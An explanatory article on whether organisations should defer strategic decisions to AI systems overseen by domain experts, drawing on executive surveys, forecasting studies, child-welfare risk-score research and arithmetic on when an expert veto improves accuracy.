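# Deferring high-stakes strategic decisions to AI systems that only domain experts supervise

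## What it means to defer a strategic decision to an AI system

Companies and governments increasingly ask AI systems what to do about decisions that boards, ministers and their advisers used to handle, such as which firms to buy, what to build and where to invest a country's savings. The system compares the options and recommends one, and in a few arrangements it also acts on its recommendation. Often the only people who guide and check it are specialists in the subject, such as engineers, bankers or doctors, because they can understand the content.

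People disagree about whether organisations should defer strategic decisions to AI systems. Some argue that an organisation should defer wherever the system's judgement is better than its staff's. Others would allow it as long as experts supervise the system and can overrule it. Critics of both positions reply that an organisation cannot hand over setting goals and answering for results, however good the advice. Much of the disagreement is about the evidence on how well systems and experts perform, but some of it arises because people use terms loosely. For example, a board that "uses AI for decisions" may use software to tidy its minutes, or it may give an AI system a vote.

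### What makes a decision strategic

A strategic decision is a choice about an organisation's direction that is costly, hard to reverse and uncertain, and it often takes years to see how good the choice was. Credit scoring is different because a bank may score thousands of applicants a month, each loan is small relative to the bank's total lending, and within a few years the bank knows which borrowers stopped paying. Learning case by case whether a decision turned out right is called outcome feedback. It lets the bank measure how often the scoring system errs and correct it, although the bank never learns how the people it refused would have repaid. Outcome feedback is also available for software that reads medical scans, because there are many scans and a biopsy or a later scan often settles what the first one showed. A patient's life can depend on the reading, so high stakes alone do not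 make a decision strategic.

The owner of a new power station sees only one result of the decision to build it, perhaps ten years later, after fuel prices and governments have changed, and never learns how the rejected option would have fared. A poor decision can turn out well by luck, so one good result is weak evidence of the adviser's skill.

Reversibility matters as much as feedback. In its 2026 report on human capital trends, the consultancy Deloitte borrows Amazon's distinction between one-way doors, decisions that are difficult or impossible to reverse, and two-way doors, decisions that can be reversed. It advises organisations to work methodically on the former and quickly on the latter. Most strategic decisions are one-way doors by this definition.

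A decision engine is an AI system that compares options and recommends or makes a decision. It might be a purpose-built model or a general chatbot with access to the company's files. A domain expert is a specialist in the subject of the decision. The expert does not have to know how AI systems fail and has no mandate to set the organisation's goals.

### An invented example: gas, batteries or waiting

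A hypothetical power utility expects demand to exceed its supply within a few years. It can build a gas plant, buy battery storage, or wait two years for better prices and forecasts. The gas plant would run for decades and could supply power through a windless week, but it would expose the utility to gas prices and future carbon rules. Batteries are quicker to install and cover the evening peak, but they run down within hours. Waiting costs little now but risks a shortage.

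The utility's AI system takes in demand forecasts, equipment prices, weather records and draft regulations, and recommends battery storage. Before the board votes on the recommendation, a grid engineer checks whether batteries can meet peak demand, a financier looks at the cost of capital, and a lawyer reads the permits and supply contracts.

### Deferring, and the degrees of delegation

Deferring to a system means adopting its recommendation because the system made it, without forming a judgement of one's own that could have differed. If the three reviewers work through the case themselves and conclude that storage is right, the utility has followed the engine's recommendation without deferring to it. But if they would have approved a gas plant just as readily had the engine recommended one, the utility has deferred, even if the minutes record an independent judgement.

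This makes deference hard to see from outside. Counting how often people override the system's recommendations is not enough to detect it, because a company with no overrides may have an excellent system or reviewers who don't check its recommendations. People may not know whether they are deferring, either. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, discussing a study from the Wharton business school, distinguishes "cognitive offloading", where a person hands over a task but keeps thinking about it, from "cognitive surrender", where the person stops thinking about it. Because the system's answers are mostly right, people who have surrendered tend to believe they are still checking.

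An organisation can also hand over more or less of the work. The standard scheme for describing this comes from human factors research. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. An earlier scale by Sheridan and Verplank used a single line of ten levels, which obscures the fact that a utility can automate all of its analysis and none of its decisions. For strategic decisions, five degrees of deferral cover most arrangements.

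| Degree | What the engine does | What people at the utility still do |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Collects demand, price and weather data | Draw up the options, analyse them, choose |
| Ranking options | Scores gas, storage and waiting, and puts them in order | Weigh the ranking and choose |
| Recommending | Puts forward storage, with reasons | Approve or override |
| Acting unless vetoed | Orders the batteries on a set date if nobody objects | Object in time |
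| Acting alone | Orders the batteries and reports afterwards | Read the report |

The biggest change is between recommending and acting unless vetoed, because the engine then no longer needs a person's approval and goes ahead unless someone objects. The table does not measure how much a board actually defers, however. A board that approves every recommendation unread gets the same result as one that lets the engine act alone, only more slowly. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken his published levels more seriously than he expected.

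Parasuraman and colleagues also point out that automation replaces some of what people do and changes their work. At the utility, three specialists who used to produce an analysis now review one produced by the AI system.

### Formal approval and real influence

That change separates approving a decision from shaping it. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), an opinion piece by the company executive Tony Bader, describes a recruiter with an AI-generated shortlist, a credit officer with a risk score and a procurement director with a ranked list of suppliers. Each makes the final choice, but only after the system has determined what deserves attention, what to leave out and which option comes first.

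Before the utility's reviewers open the file, the engine might already have examined forty combinations of technology, size and site and dropped all but three. One option it dropped was paying large factories to use less power at peak times. It has also assumed a working life for the batteries and a future price for carbon. Its summary puts storage on the first page and the alternatives in an annex. The project timetable is based on storage going ahead unless the board asks for more work, and the board approves the project.

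The reviewers had full authority to reject storage in favour of gas, but they had no practical way to choose the factory scheme because none of them saw it. Asking for other options would have taken weeks, and they would have needed a reason to ask. The battery lifetime is easier to catch, if the financier thinks to look for it and the engine's file shows it. A recommendation is opaque when the person receiving it cannot inspect or test its actual grounds. Even a diligent reviewer can then assess only the conclusion.

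Bader offers no measurements, and human staff have always steered decisions through the options they present. A chief of staff who gives a minister three options, two of them absurd, has in effect made the choice. This suggests that the problem lies more in how organisations prepare decisions than in AI itself. But a minister who knows her staff can guess at their slant and ask a rival department for a second paper. If every department starts from the same AI system, that second paper may contain the same omissions.

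Bader proposes recording what the system ranked, filtered, summarised and set as the default, alongside the name of the person who approved the decision. Deloitte similarly recommends logging every disagreement between people and the system. These records would show where the system had influence, but not whether the reviewers could have resisted it. Their ability to resist depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice, or to miss what it omits, despite available evidence that the advice is wrong.

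### Whom expert supervision leaves out

Expert supervision means that domain experts set up the system, review its recommendations and may overrule them. At the utility, a grid engineer, a financier and a lawyer do this. They know their own fields well, but together they still lack some of what the decision requires.

None of these experts specialises in how AI systems go wrong. The engineer can tell whether a bank of batteries will keep the grid stable, but she has no particular reason to know that rewording the request might change how the AI system ranks the options, or to suspect that its weather records end before the last severe winter. Referring the decision to her superiors may not help. The obstacles Deloitte lists include managers who are not ready to supervise AI and executives who know too little about it to contribute to oversight.

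The reviewers also lack authority over goals. The choice between gas and storage depends on how much risk of a blackout the utility should accept in exchange for lower bills or lower emissions, which can't be settled by engineering. That decision belongs to the board, the regulator or an elected government, and directors have legal duties for it that no software can take on. But goals are entered into the engine as numbers, and it needs a cost for each hour of lost supply to compare the options. If the engineer entered a plausible figure during setup, she set one of the utility's goals without the authority to do so, and probably without noticing.

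The decision also affects the households that pay the bills, the plant's neighbours and the factory that would lose power first. The little polling that exists suggests that they would want a say. In the survey behind Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, only 34% of respondents would let AI assist with hiring decisions without making the final call, and 26% would let it assist with parole. About three quarters wanted companies to disclose when AI makes decisions about customers. These questions concern judgements about individuals, so they are an imperfect guide to views on power stations.

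### How common the practice is

Many surveys of executives cover AI and decisions, but they measure use, trust or discussion rather than deferring in the sense above.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) has the soundest sample, covering almost 6,000 chief executives, finance chiefs and other executives at firms selected by stratified sampling in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They responded between November 2025 and January 2026, according to NBER's digest of the study, *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*. More than two thirds of top executives used AI regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and a quarter did not use it at all. Such limited use suggests that executives are not handing over their jobs, but deference could still be common, because reading and approving a recommendation can take just ten minutes.

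Executives appear to use AI less for strategic decisions than for general work. Capgemini Research Institute's *Inside the C-Suite* (2026) surveyed 500 top executives, including 100 chief executives, and more than half said that they use AI to support or inform strategic decisions. Most of these do so selectively, and the report puts the share who "actively" use it at one in six. TechIntelPro's *73% of organizations see gap in agentic AI vision vs reality* reports from the same survey that executives currently use AI mainly for emails, meeting notes, research and analysis, and that 1% expect AI to be able to make certain strategic decisions on its own within one to three years.

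Peck (2026), in *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves*, reports for Axios on an August 2026 survey by Charter, a workplace research and media company. Charter questioned 5,002 American office workers who already used AI at work, all at companies with at least 100 employees. Of the 503 executives, a group that included vice presidents and founders, 32.8% said they trust AI more than their own judgement, compared with 34.8% of managers and 16.3% of staff who manage nobody. The sampling error for executives is roughly four points either way, so the difference between executives and managers means little, but the gap between both groups and other staff is too wide to be explained by chance. As Peck notes, Charter measured what people say about trust, not whether they follow AI's advice when a decision is consequential.

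Different wording produces a very different result. *Workplace Trust in AI* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that 97% of more than 1,000 American workers surveyed by Resume Now, a company that sells an AI résumé builder, turned first to their own judgement or to that of colleagues or managers. The two results do not strictly conflict, because someone can consult her own judgement first and still trust the machine more.

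The most dramatic figures come from a survey of 200 British private-sector leaders, which the research firm 3Gem ran in the second half of 2025 for Confluent, a company that sells data-streaming software. ITPro's *Swamped with decisions to make, managers turn to AI* reports that 62% use AI to make "the majority of their decisions", that 46% now rely on AI more than on colleagues' advice, and that 70% second-guess themselves when their judgement conflicts with the AI's recommendation. But Confluent's own summary, *Quick Thinking 2.0*, says that 62% use AI "to make their decisions", without mentioning a majority, and adds that 59% still frequently rely on gut instinct. DIGIT reports that the 46% "would rely" on AI over colleagues, which describes what they are willing to do rather than what they already do. CMOtech UK reports that 94% of respondents agreed that all data-driven organisations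 should employ data streaming engineers, who work with the kind of product Confluent sells. The 70% figure comes closest to measuring deference, but the sample was small and Confluent has a commercial interest in the subject.

A larger commercial survey is also vaguely worded. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) covers a poll that the software company SAS commissioned of 2,700 decision-makers in 28 countries. Nearly 90% said AI agents play "some decision-making role" in their organisations, a phrase that could cover every row of the table above except perhaps the first. Only 66% said they trust such agents.

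Most of the evidence on boards is about using AI to prepare for meetings and decisions. Birchall (2026), in the Fortune article *Bots in the boardroom*, describes directors who use AI to summarise long papers, track markets and argue against proposed deals. Lloyds Banking Group acknowledged in April 2026 that it uses an AI agent to plan agendas and do analysis before high-level meetings. Cooper and Morrison (2026), in *How boards are using AI today*, found for Deloitte that nearly half of public companies had not formally enabled AI for board work, and that most respondents did not know whether their directors used such tools. Yet OnBoard (2026), which sells board software, reports from a survey of 531 governance professionals that 92% of the directors among them use AI for board work, while 63% of boards have no formal policy on it. Both findings can be true if directors are pasting board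 papers into tools they chose themselves, which would leave the company with no record of what influenced them.

Pantelides (2026), in *Board decision-making under pressure as AI forces leaders into higher-stakes choices*, reports that 84% of 405 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs said their boards had discussed which decisions should remain human-led. The survey is by Board Intelligence, which sells AI software to boards. According to Birchall, 49% of respondents said their board is actively reviewing which decisions people should continue to make. The figure has a different meaning in Chandler (2026), *AI in the Boardroom*, which presents the 49% as boards that have reached "the implementation stage" of bringing AI into their decisions.

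Formal delegation is rare. Chandler cites Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund with an AI member on its investment committee. Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, went further in 2025 and gave a vote to an AI board member called SKAI. The fund's chief executive says SKAI voted on every item at its first meeting. The country's financial regulator says the appointment breaches national law, but SKAI remains on the board as a pilot.

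## The case for deferring: systems that judge better than experts

Supporters of deferring to AI argue that if a system judges better than the people who would otherwise decide, leaving the decision to those people is reckless, because a bad decision harms customers and citizens whoever makes it. Many people instead think it reckless to give an AI a vote on a board, as with SKAI in Kazakhstan. The argument for deferring is much older than modern AI. Psychologists were comparing expert judgement with simple arithmetic in the first half of the twentieth century, and the experts have seldom done better in such comparisons.

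### Formulas against professionals

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared two ways of predicting what people would do, such as whether a parolee would offend again or how a student would fare at college. In the clinical method, a professional studies the case and forms an opinion, while the statistical method uses a fixed formula or a table of past cases to turn the facts into a prediction. The formulas did at least as well as the professionals in nearly every study, even though some of them only counted how many favourable facts applied.

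In 2000, William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies from health and psychology that compared statistical predictions with professionals' judgments. The statistical method was about 10% more accurate on average. It was clearly more accurate in between a third and a half of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the professionals were clearly more accurate in 6% to 16%. The typical advantage is modest, but it held over experienced professionals as well as novices, and a formula costs almost nothing to run.

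Meehl himself raised the best-known objection. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, because he goes most weeks. Anyone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the formula. Defenders of formulas accept this but reply that professionals make such exceptions too often. Every case has something unusual about it, and most of these details don't affect the outcome, so an expert who overrides the formula for each of them will introduce more errors than she corrects.

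### Why experts fall short

Part of the explanation is that people are inconsistent. A loan officer may approve an application on Monday that she would have refused on Friday, and one of those decisions must be wrong. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg built formulas that imitated individual clinicians by working out how each one had weighed the results of a personality test. The formulas usually diagnosed patients more accurately than the clinicians they copied. They contained no extra knowledge, and their only advantage was that they weighed the results the same way every time.

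People also have limited attention, whereas a formula can weigh every fact in the file. When the utility's financier compares gas with storage, she can hold only a few considerations in mind, so she concentrates on those that seem most important and may drop others that matter.

Overconfidence makes both problems worse, because an expert who is sure of her answer has no reason to check it. The best evidence on this comes from Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), for which he collected tens of thousands of forecasts over about two decades from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. As a group they did little better than chance and worse than simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened roughly 15% of the time. Specialists were hardly more accurate in their own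 field than well-informed people from outside it.

Tetlock's questions, about wars, elections and economies, are closer to strategy than Meehl's, which concerned parolees. But the rules that beat the experts needed a series of past figures to extend, and the utility has no such series for its choice between gas and storage. For a long time, strategists could therefore accept Meehl's findings without feeling threatened by them. That position is weaker now that language models can produce an opinion on a one-off project from a written description.

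### Thirty live ventures

Early tests of language models on business plans compared them with investors. In 2024 Felipe Csaszar, a professor of strategy at the University of Michigan, and his colleagues Harsh Ketkar and Hyunjin Kim found a correlation of 0.52 between a model's ratings of start-up pitches and those of venture capitalists. This correlation shows substantial agreement, but it doesn't show that either the model or the investors were right.

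In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked language models and people to predict the results of 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter, a website where the public pays in advance for products that inventors hope to make. All the projects had launched after the models' training data ended. The researchers gave the models and people the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words, which left out the amount raised so far. They collected all predictions over three days in the autumn of 2025 and deposited them in a public archive before the results came in.

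Each of 19 language models compared all 435 possible pairs of the 30 projects twice, once in each order, predicting which project would raise more money. Each model's ranking ordered the projects by how many of these 870 comparisons they won. The researchers also recruited managers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and kept 346 after removing those who seemed to have used AI or failed attention checks. Each manager judged only three pairs, so the managers' ranking combines hundreds of people's judgements. Three investors, all current or recent MBA students with experience in fields such as venture capital and banking, ranked all 30 projects on paper while on camera.

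The researchers scored each ranking by its rank correlation with the actual order of funds raised. Without ties, this is 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*³ − *n*), where *n* is the number of projects and *d* is the difference between a project's predicted and actual place. A perfect ranking scores 1, a random one about 0, and a completely reversed one −1. The share of project pairs ranked in the right order is easier to picture, and it usually rises and falls with the correlation.

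| Who ranked the projects | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Out of 435, about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% | 344 |
| GPT-5 Mini, the second best | 0.71 | 78% | 339 |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 291 |
| 346 managers combined | 0.19 | 56% | 244 |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | 226 |
| Guessing at random | 0 | 50% | 218 |

In their introduction and discussion, Csaszar and colleagues say the best investor ranked only about 60% of pairs correctly, which makes the gap look wider. The 67% they report in their results fits a correlation of 0.45 better.

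Seven of the 19 models scored below the best investor, including two of Anthropic's most capable models at the time. A firm that picked its model by reputation could easily have chosen one of these. The leading models did well again when the researchers repeated the exercise with 26 new projects. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.65 and a version of GPT-5 scored 0.69. No people took part in this second round, so it shows only that the models' earlier success was not due to chance.

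An investor would care more about finding the few big successes than about getting the whole ranking right. By that measure the managers looked far better. The five projects they ranked highest raised 85% as much as the actual top five, compared with 50% for the best investor, and twelve of the 23 rankings exceeded 83%. But two projects raised more than three quarters of the top five's money, so this score depends almost entirely on whether a ranking put both of them in its top five.

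### Adding a human to the best model

Csaszar and colleagues also tested whether people and models do better together. They put all participants' scores on a common scale, added one person's scores to one model's with equal weight, and ranked the projects again. The best investor and Gemini 2.5 Pro together reached 0.67, well above the investor's 0.45 but below Gemini's 0.74. No combination of a person and a model beat Gemini alone. Combining Gemini with GPT-5 Mini gave 0.77, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

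This happened because the investor was less accurate than Gemini and agreed with it too often to correct many of its mistakes. If two rankings have correlations *a* and *b* with the outcome and *c* with each other, an equal blend should score roughly (*a* + *b*) / √(2 + 2*c*). The investor's ranking correlated 0.50 with Gemini's, so the formula predicts about 0.69, close to the actual result. Giving the investor less weight would hardly have helped, because even the ideal weights, which nobody could have known in advance, would have raised the score only to about 0.75.

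The same formula shows when a human does help. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, scored 0.48 alone, about the same as the best investor, but its ranking had little in common with his. A blend of the two rankings scored 0.61, better than either alone. The study therefore supports leaving people out when the model is much better than they are, but not when the two are evenly matched.

Csaszar and colleagues argue that when a model already beats people by a wide margin on a well-defined task, a person who filters its answers can make them worse. They call this danger an "augmentation trap". They recommend that people frame the question and gather the information beforehand, then act on the forecast. *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* (Smelser, 2026) quotes a blunter statement from Csaszar's interview with his university: "If you include a human in the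 mix, performance decreases."

That goes further than the experiment, in which no person saw a model's answer. The researchers combined the separate rankings mathematically afterwards. An investor who reads the model's reasoning might spot a mistake or abandon a correct view of his own, and Csaszar and colleagues acknowledge that working together could produce different results.

### How much the tournament proves

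The sample is small. The difference between Gemini and the best investor has a p-value of 0.063, which passes the researchers' 10% threshold for significance but not the more common 5%. The evidence for a gap between Gemini and the managers is much stronger, with a p-value of 0.001.

The human side was also weaker than "experienced managers and investors" suggests. The managers earned $7.50 for about 15 minutes of work, with a small chance of a bonus. The three investors were in business school or had just left it, and they were too few to represent the profession. Both groups worked from short summaries, so they couldn't question a founder or call a supplier, which might have given a good investor an advantage. GPT-5 wrote those summaries, and their style may have favored versions of GPT-5, which took four of the top five places, although Gemini came first.

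Crowdfunding also differs from most strategic decisions because the result arrives within weeks and depends on whether thousands of strangers like a product. A model trained on enormous amounts of public writing may be unusually good at predicting popular taste, but that skill would be less useful to a utility choosing between gas and batteries.

Developers have since replaced the models in the study with more capable ones, which probably strengthens the case for deferring. Csaszar and colleagues found that models with higher scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, tended to predict better. This evidence is only suggestive because the study covered just 19 models, and nobody has yet run the same tournament with the newer systems.

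### AI systems in forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments cover a much wider range of subjects. Entrants give probabilities for events such as elections or company results, and the organisers score these forecasts once the outcome is known. In February, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) said that AI models were not yet better than its professional forecasters, but projected that the models would overtake them by mid-2027.

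The gap has since almost closed. Metaculus compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots. A score of zero means the teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the professionals were ahead. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. Metaculus put them at −1.25 in the spring of 2026, and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports −0.26 for the summer. Neither of the 2026 gaps is statistically significant. The best individuals still have an edge, but it is shrinking. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

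Adding weaker judges to stronger ones can lower accuracy even when all of them are bots. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the top ten.

In September 2026 an AI system became the first to win the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants. Other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. A year earlier, a simpler bot built on Gemini 2.5 Pro had finished 37th of 551, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. But people enter the cup by choice, so the best human forecasters may not have taken part. The cup's questions also resolve within four months.

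Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a newsletter article by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, calls such results "exhibition results" for this reason. The writer used to think that weaker judgement would hold AI systems back, but he now believes that human forecasters often use judgement in place of analysis that would take too long. An AI system can do that analysis. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. This is the old point about limited attention, applied to much more material.

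AI systems have also been compared with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. However, the superforecasters last made predictions for this test in 2024, so the institute estimates how they would do on today's questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems are being compared with past human performance. The company has a commercial interest in this objection, but the institute also accepts that its estimate grows less reliable with time and plans a new human round.

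Superforecasters are generalists, and a company would more often rely on specialists, but the two groups may be similarly accurate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and domain experts performed about equally well on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. If that holds more widely, a system that matches superforecasters also matches the experts who would supervise it. In tournaments so far, AI systems are drawing level with the best human forecasters. The clearest evidence that they do better than experts still comes from the Kickstarter study.

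### What a veto costs

Supporters of deferring conclude that letting an expert veto a system with better judgment makes decisions worse. Suppose the best investor in the Kickstarter study had overruled Gemini every time they disagreed about which of two projects would raise more. The final ranking would have been his own, with 67% of pairs in the right order instead of 79%, or about 52 fewer pairs. To improve on Gemini, he would have had to save his veto for disagreements in which he was more likely to be right. Pooled experiments suggest that people find this hard, since humans and AI together do worse on average than the better of the two alone.

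On this view, refusing to defer also does harm. If the utility's engineer overrules a sound recommendation for batteries and the board builds a gas plant, households may pay for her mistake for decades. Few people would blame her for using her professional judgement, and nobody would see how the batteries would have done. But a board that made an equally bad decision on a system's advice would face an inquiry. Supporters say that people should judge both errors by the harm they do.

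Proponents of deferring add that good human forecasts are scarce. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the AI company FutureSearch produces one in ten minutes for a few dollars. An organisation that insists on human forecasters will therefore make many decisions without a proper forecast. Dan Schwarz, a co-founder of FutureSearch, predicts in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that by 2030 today's decision-making will look like "complete Stone Age thinking". Schwarz has a commercial interest in that prediction, but the difference in price is real.

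The argument depends on the system judging the particular decision better than experts do, and choosing a strategy involves more than forecasting events. The utility builds power stations too rarely to check the system's record on them. Supporters reply that the utility has trusted its engineers for years without having or asking for such a record.

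## The case for expert supervision, and when a check adds accuracy

People who favour expert supervision can accept that a system is right more often than the specialists who check it, but they argue that the two make different mistakes. If the utility's engineer can catch a few of the engine's bad recommendations without rejecting good ones, the utility decides better with her than without her, even though her own forecasts are less accurate than the engine's. The disagreement with those who would defer to the system is therefore largely about how well experts choose when to intervene.

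### What an expert can add

An expert may have information that the system lacks. In Meehl's standard example, a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema, but the professor has just broken his leg. Overruling the formula is safe because a broken leg almost always keeps a person at home, anyone can verify it, and it is too rare to have been built into the formula. A prisoner's new job doesn't justify overruling a formula in the same way, because many past prisoners also had new jobs and the formula already reflects their outcomes.

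The utility's lawyer has a broken-leg case if she hears on the morning of the vote that the owner of the battery site has pulled out of the lease. The financier's feeling that battery prices can't keep falling doesn't count as one, because the engine already has the same price history and probably the same arguments.

Language models weaken this argument for a human veto. Meehl's formulas had no place to enter a broken leg, but the lawyer can type her news into the engine and ask again. She supplies the fact and the engine still makes the judgement, which is close to what Csaszar and colleagues recommend. Supporters of supervision can answer that people often realise a fact matters only when they see a recommendation that leaves it out. Some knowledge, such as a minister's private remark, may also be too sensitive to enter. Either way, an expert has to read the recommendation, even if she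 sends it back more often than she overrules it.

Experts may also notice sooner that conditions have changed. An engineer who talks to heating installers could learn that households are switching to electric heat pumps a year before the demand figures show it, while an AI system that relies on those figures would keep planning for a summer peak. But experts also predict changes that don't happen. The specialists in Tetlock's study did worse than the assumption that recent trends would continue.

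### Child-protection workers and faulty scores

Some of the best field evidence for supervision comes from *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), a study of a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that condenses hundreds of administrative records into a risk score from 1 to 20. If a child's score for the risk of removal from home was 18 or more, the tool labelled the case a mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

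The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed the tool wrong values, often zeros. Most of the scores workers saw were right or nearly right, but some were far from what the model should have produced. The researchers could not ethically have given workers wrong scores on purpose, but by recalculating the scores afterwards, they could see how workers behaved when the tool was wrong.

Workers used more than the displayed score to decide which cases to investigate. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent investigators to almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and to around 30% of the rest. When the fault hid a case's mandatory label, they were about as likely to investigate as if the label had appeared. Later findings supported these choices. Among investigated families with displayed scores in the same range, the county provided services to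 more than half of those whose risk the tool had understated, compared with 15% of the others.

They were worse at spotting exaggerated risk. Workers overruled the tool, by not investigating, in 43% of the cases it wrongly labelled mandatory, but also in 34% of all the cases it labelled mandatory. Below the highest band of scores, the study found no clear sign that workers recognised overestimates.

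De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers could catch errors because they still had the call itself and the county's records, which contained the correct family history, and because they had learned to do the job before the tool arrived. Nobody knows whether people who started with the tool would do as well.

In this study, a score is wrong if it differs from the one the model should have given. A worker who reads the same records as the model can partly reconstruct that score, so the study is better evidence that experts can correct miscalculated scores than that they can improve on correctly calculated ones. The workers also seem to have corrected individual scores without finding the underlying fault, since the researchers think the workers might have found it if the tool had displayed its inputs.

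*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial, with a sample of 4,681, in an American county where teams of about five social workers decide which child welfare reports to investigate. For a random selection of families, the teams could consult a score that predicted whether the county would place the child in foster care within two years. They were free to ignore the score, but they consulted it in at least 73% of those decisions. Children in this group later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group, although the overall rate of investigation stayed the same.

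The teams considered more than the scores when deciding which families to investigate. Their notes suggest that the score spared them from searching through a family's history, so they could concentrate on recent changes at home, which were missing from the tool's data. Teams can also consider whether another visit would reduce the danger to a child, while the score measures only how much danger there is.

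Grimon and Mills estimate that the algorithm would have done worse on its own, both at protecting children and at avoiding excessive investigation of Hispanic and low-income families. They simulated this result because legal and practical obstacles ruled out a group in which the algorithm decided alone. The tool was also a fairly simple statistical formula that used only past child-welfare records, so the workers always had information that it lacked. Supervisors have less to add when a decision engine already draws on the utility's files, the draft regulations and the trade press.

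### When a veto raises accuracy

Whether a check helps depends on how often the system is right and how well the expert can tell its errors from its good advice. Take a choice between two options, and let the system be right with probability *a*. The expert overrules a share *d* of its errors and a share *f* of its correct recommendations. With only two options, overruling an error always produces the right answer, and overruling good advice always produces the wrong one. Accuracy with the check is therefore

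*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*d*

This is higher than *a* only if the errors she corrects, (1 − *a*)*d*, outnumber the good recommendations she spoils, *af*. Rearranged, the condition is

*d*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

The right-hand side is 4 for a system that is right 80% of the time and 19 for one that is right 95% of the time. To add accuracy, an expert who supervises the better system must be more than 19 times as likely to overrule a bad recommendation as a good one. The required ratio is so high because good recommendations greatly outnumber bad ones, so even a low rate of false alarms means overruling many good ones.

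Suppose an engineer overrules half of a system's errors and a tenth of its good advice, a ratio of 5. Her effect over 1,000 recommendations would be as follows.

| System alone | Ratio needed | Errors she corrects | Good advice she spoils | Accuracy with her check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 150 | 70 | 78% |
| 80% | 4 | 100 | 80 | 82% |
| 90% | 9 | 50 | 90 | 86% |
| 95% | 19 | 25 | 95 | 88% |

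The reviewer makes the two weaker systems more accurate and the two stronger ones less accurate, although she is equally discerning with all four. Her review stops adding accuracy once the system is right about 83% of the time. A review that was useful when a utility introduced it could therefore become harmful after the system is upgraded.

An expert who judges less well than the system, like the investor in the Kickstarter study, can still help by vetoing only the clearest errors. A lawyer who intervenes only when she has a broken-leg fact might overrule a tenth of the system's bad recommendations and one in a thousand of its good ones, a ratio of 100. She would pass the test easily even if the system were right 95% of the time, but she would add only about four correct decisions per thousand.

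A check becomes more valuable when changed conditions make the system less accurate. If an upheaval in the energy market cuts the system's accuracy from 95% to 60%, the required ratio falls from 19 to 1.5, and the engineer in the table becomes very useful. A fixed rule about when she may intervene will therefore be wrong either before or after the upheaval, and she may not realise which period she is in.

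In Allegheny County, workers overruled 43% of the wrong labels and 34% of all labels. By the same arithmetic, their vetoes would have produced more correct labels than accepting every label only if about 40% or more of the labels were wrong, which seems unlikely because most of the scores were right or close. But the workers' task was to find children who needed help, and a family with a correctly calculated label might still not have needed a visit.

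### Weighing errors by their cost

So far every mistake has counted the same. Now let acting on a bad recommendation cost *M* and overruling a good one cost *N*. The check reduces the expected loss if

*d*/*f* > [*a*/(1 − *a*)] × (*N*/*M*)

If a missed error causes ten times the loss of a needless override, the ratio needed with a 95% system falls from 19 to 1.9. The engineer in the table, who cut that system's accuracy to 88%, is now worth having. Over 1,000 recommendations, she prevents 25 errors that would each have caused 10 units of loss and introduces 95 that each cause one unit. This reduces the total loss by 155 units, before subtracting her salary and the effect of the delay.

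Supporters of supervision can therefore concede that experts lower accuracy and still defend the check, but only for vetoes in the safer direction. Suppose a blackout would cost the utility's customers ten times as much as surplus capacity. If the engineer insists on building when the engine recommends waiting, a needless veto only wastes money. In the reverse case, it may cause a blackout, and the ratio she needs with a 95% system rises to 190.

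This suggests making it easy for experts to add caution and hard for them to remove it. Under Allegheny County's rule, for example, workers needed a supervisor's approval to close a high-scoring case but not to investigate a low-scoring one. Somebody still has to decide how much worse too little caution is than too much, which is a judgement about goals.

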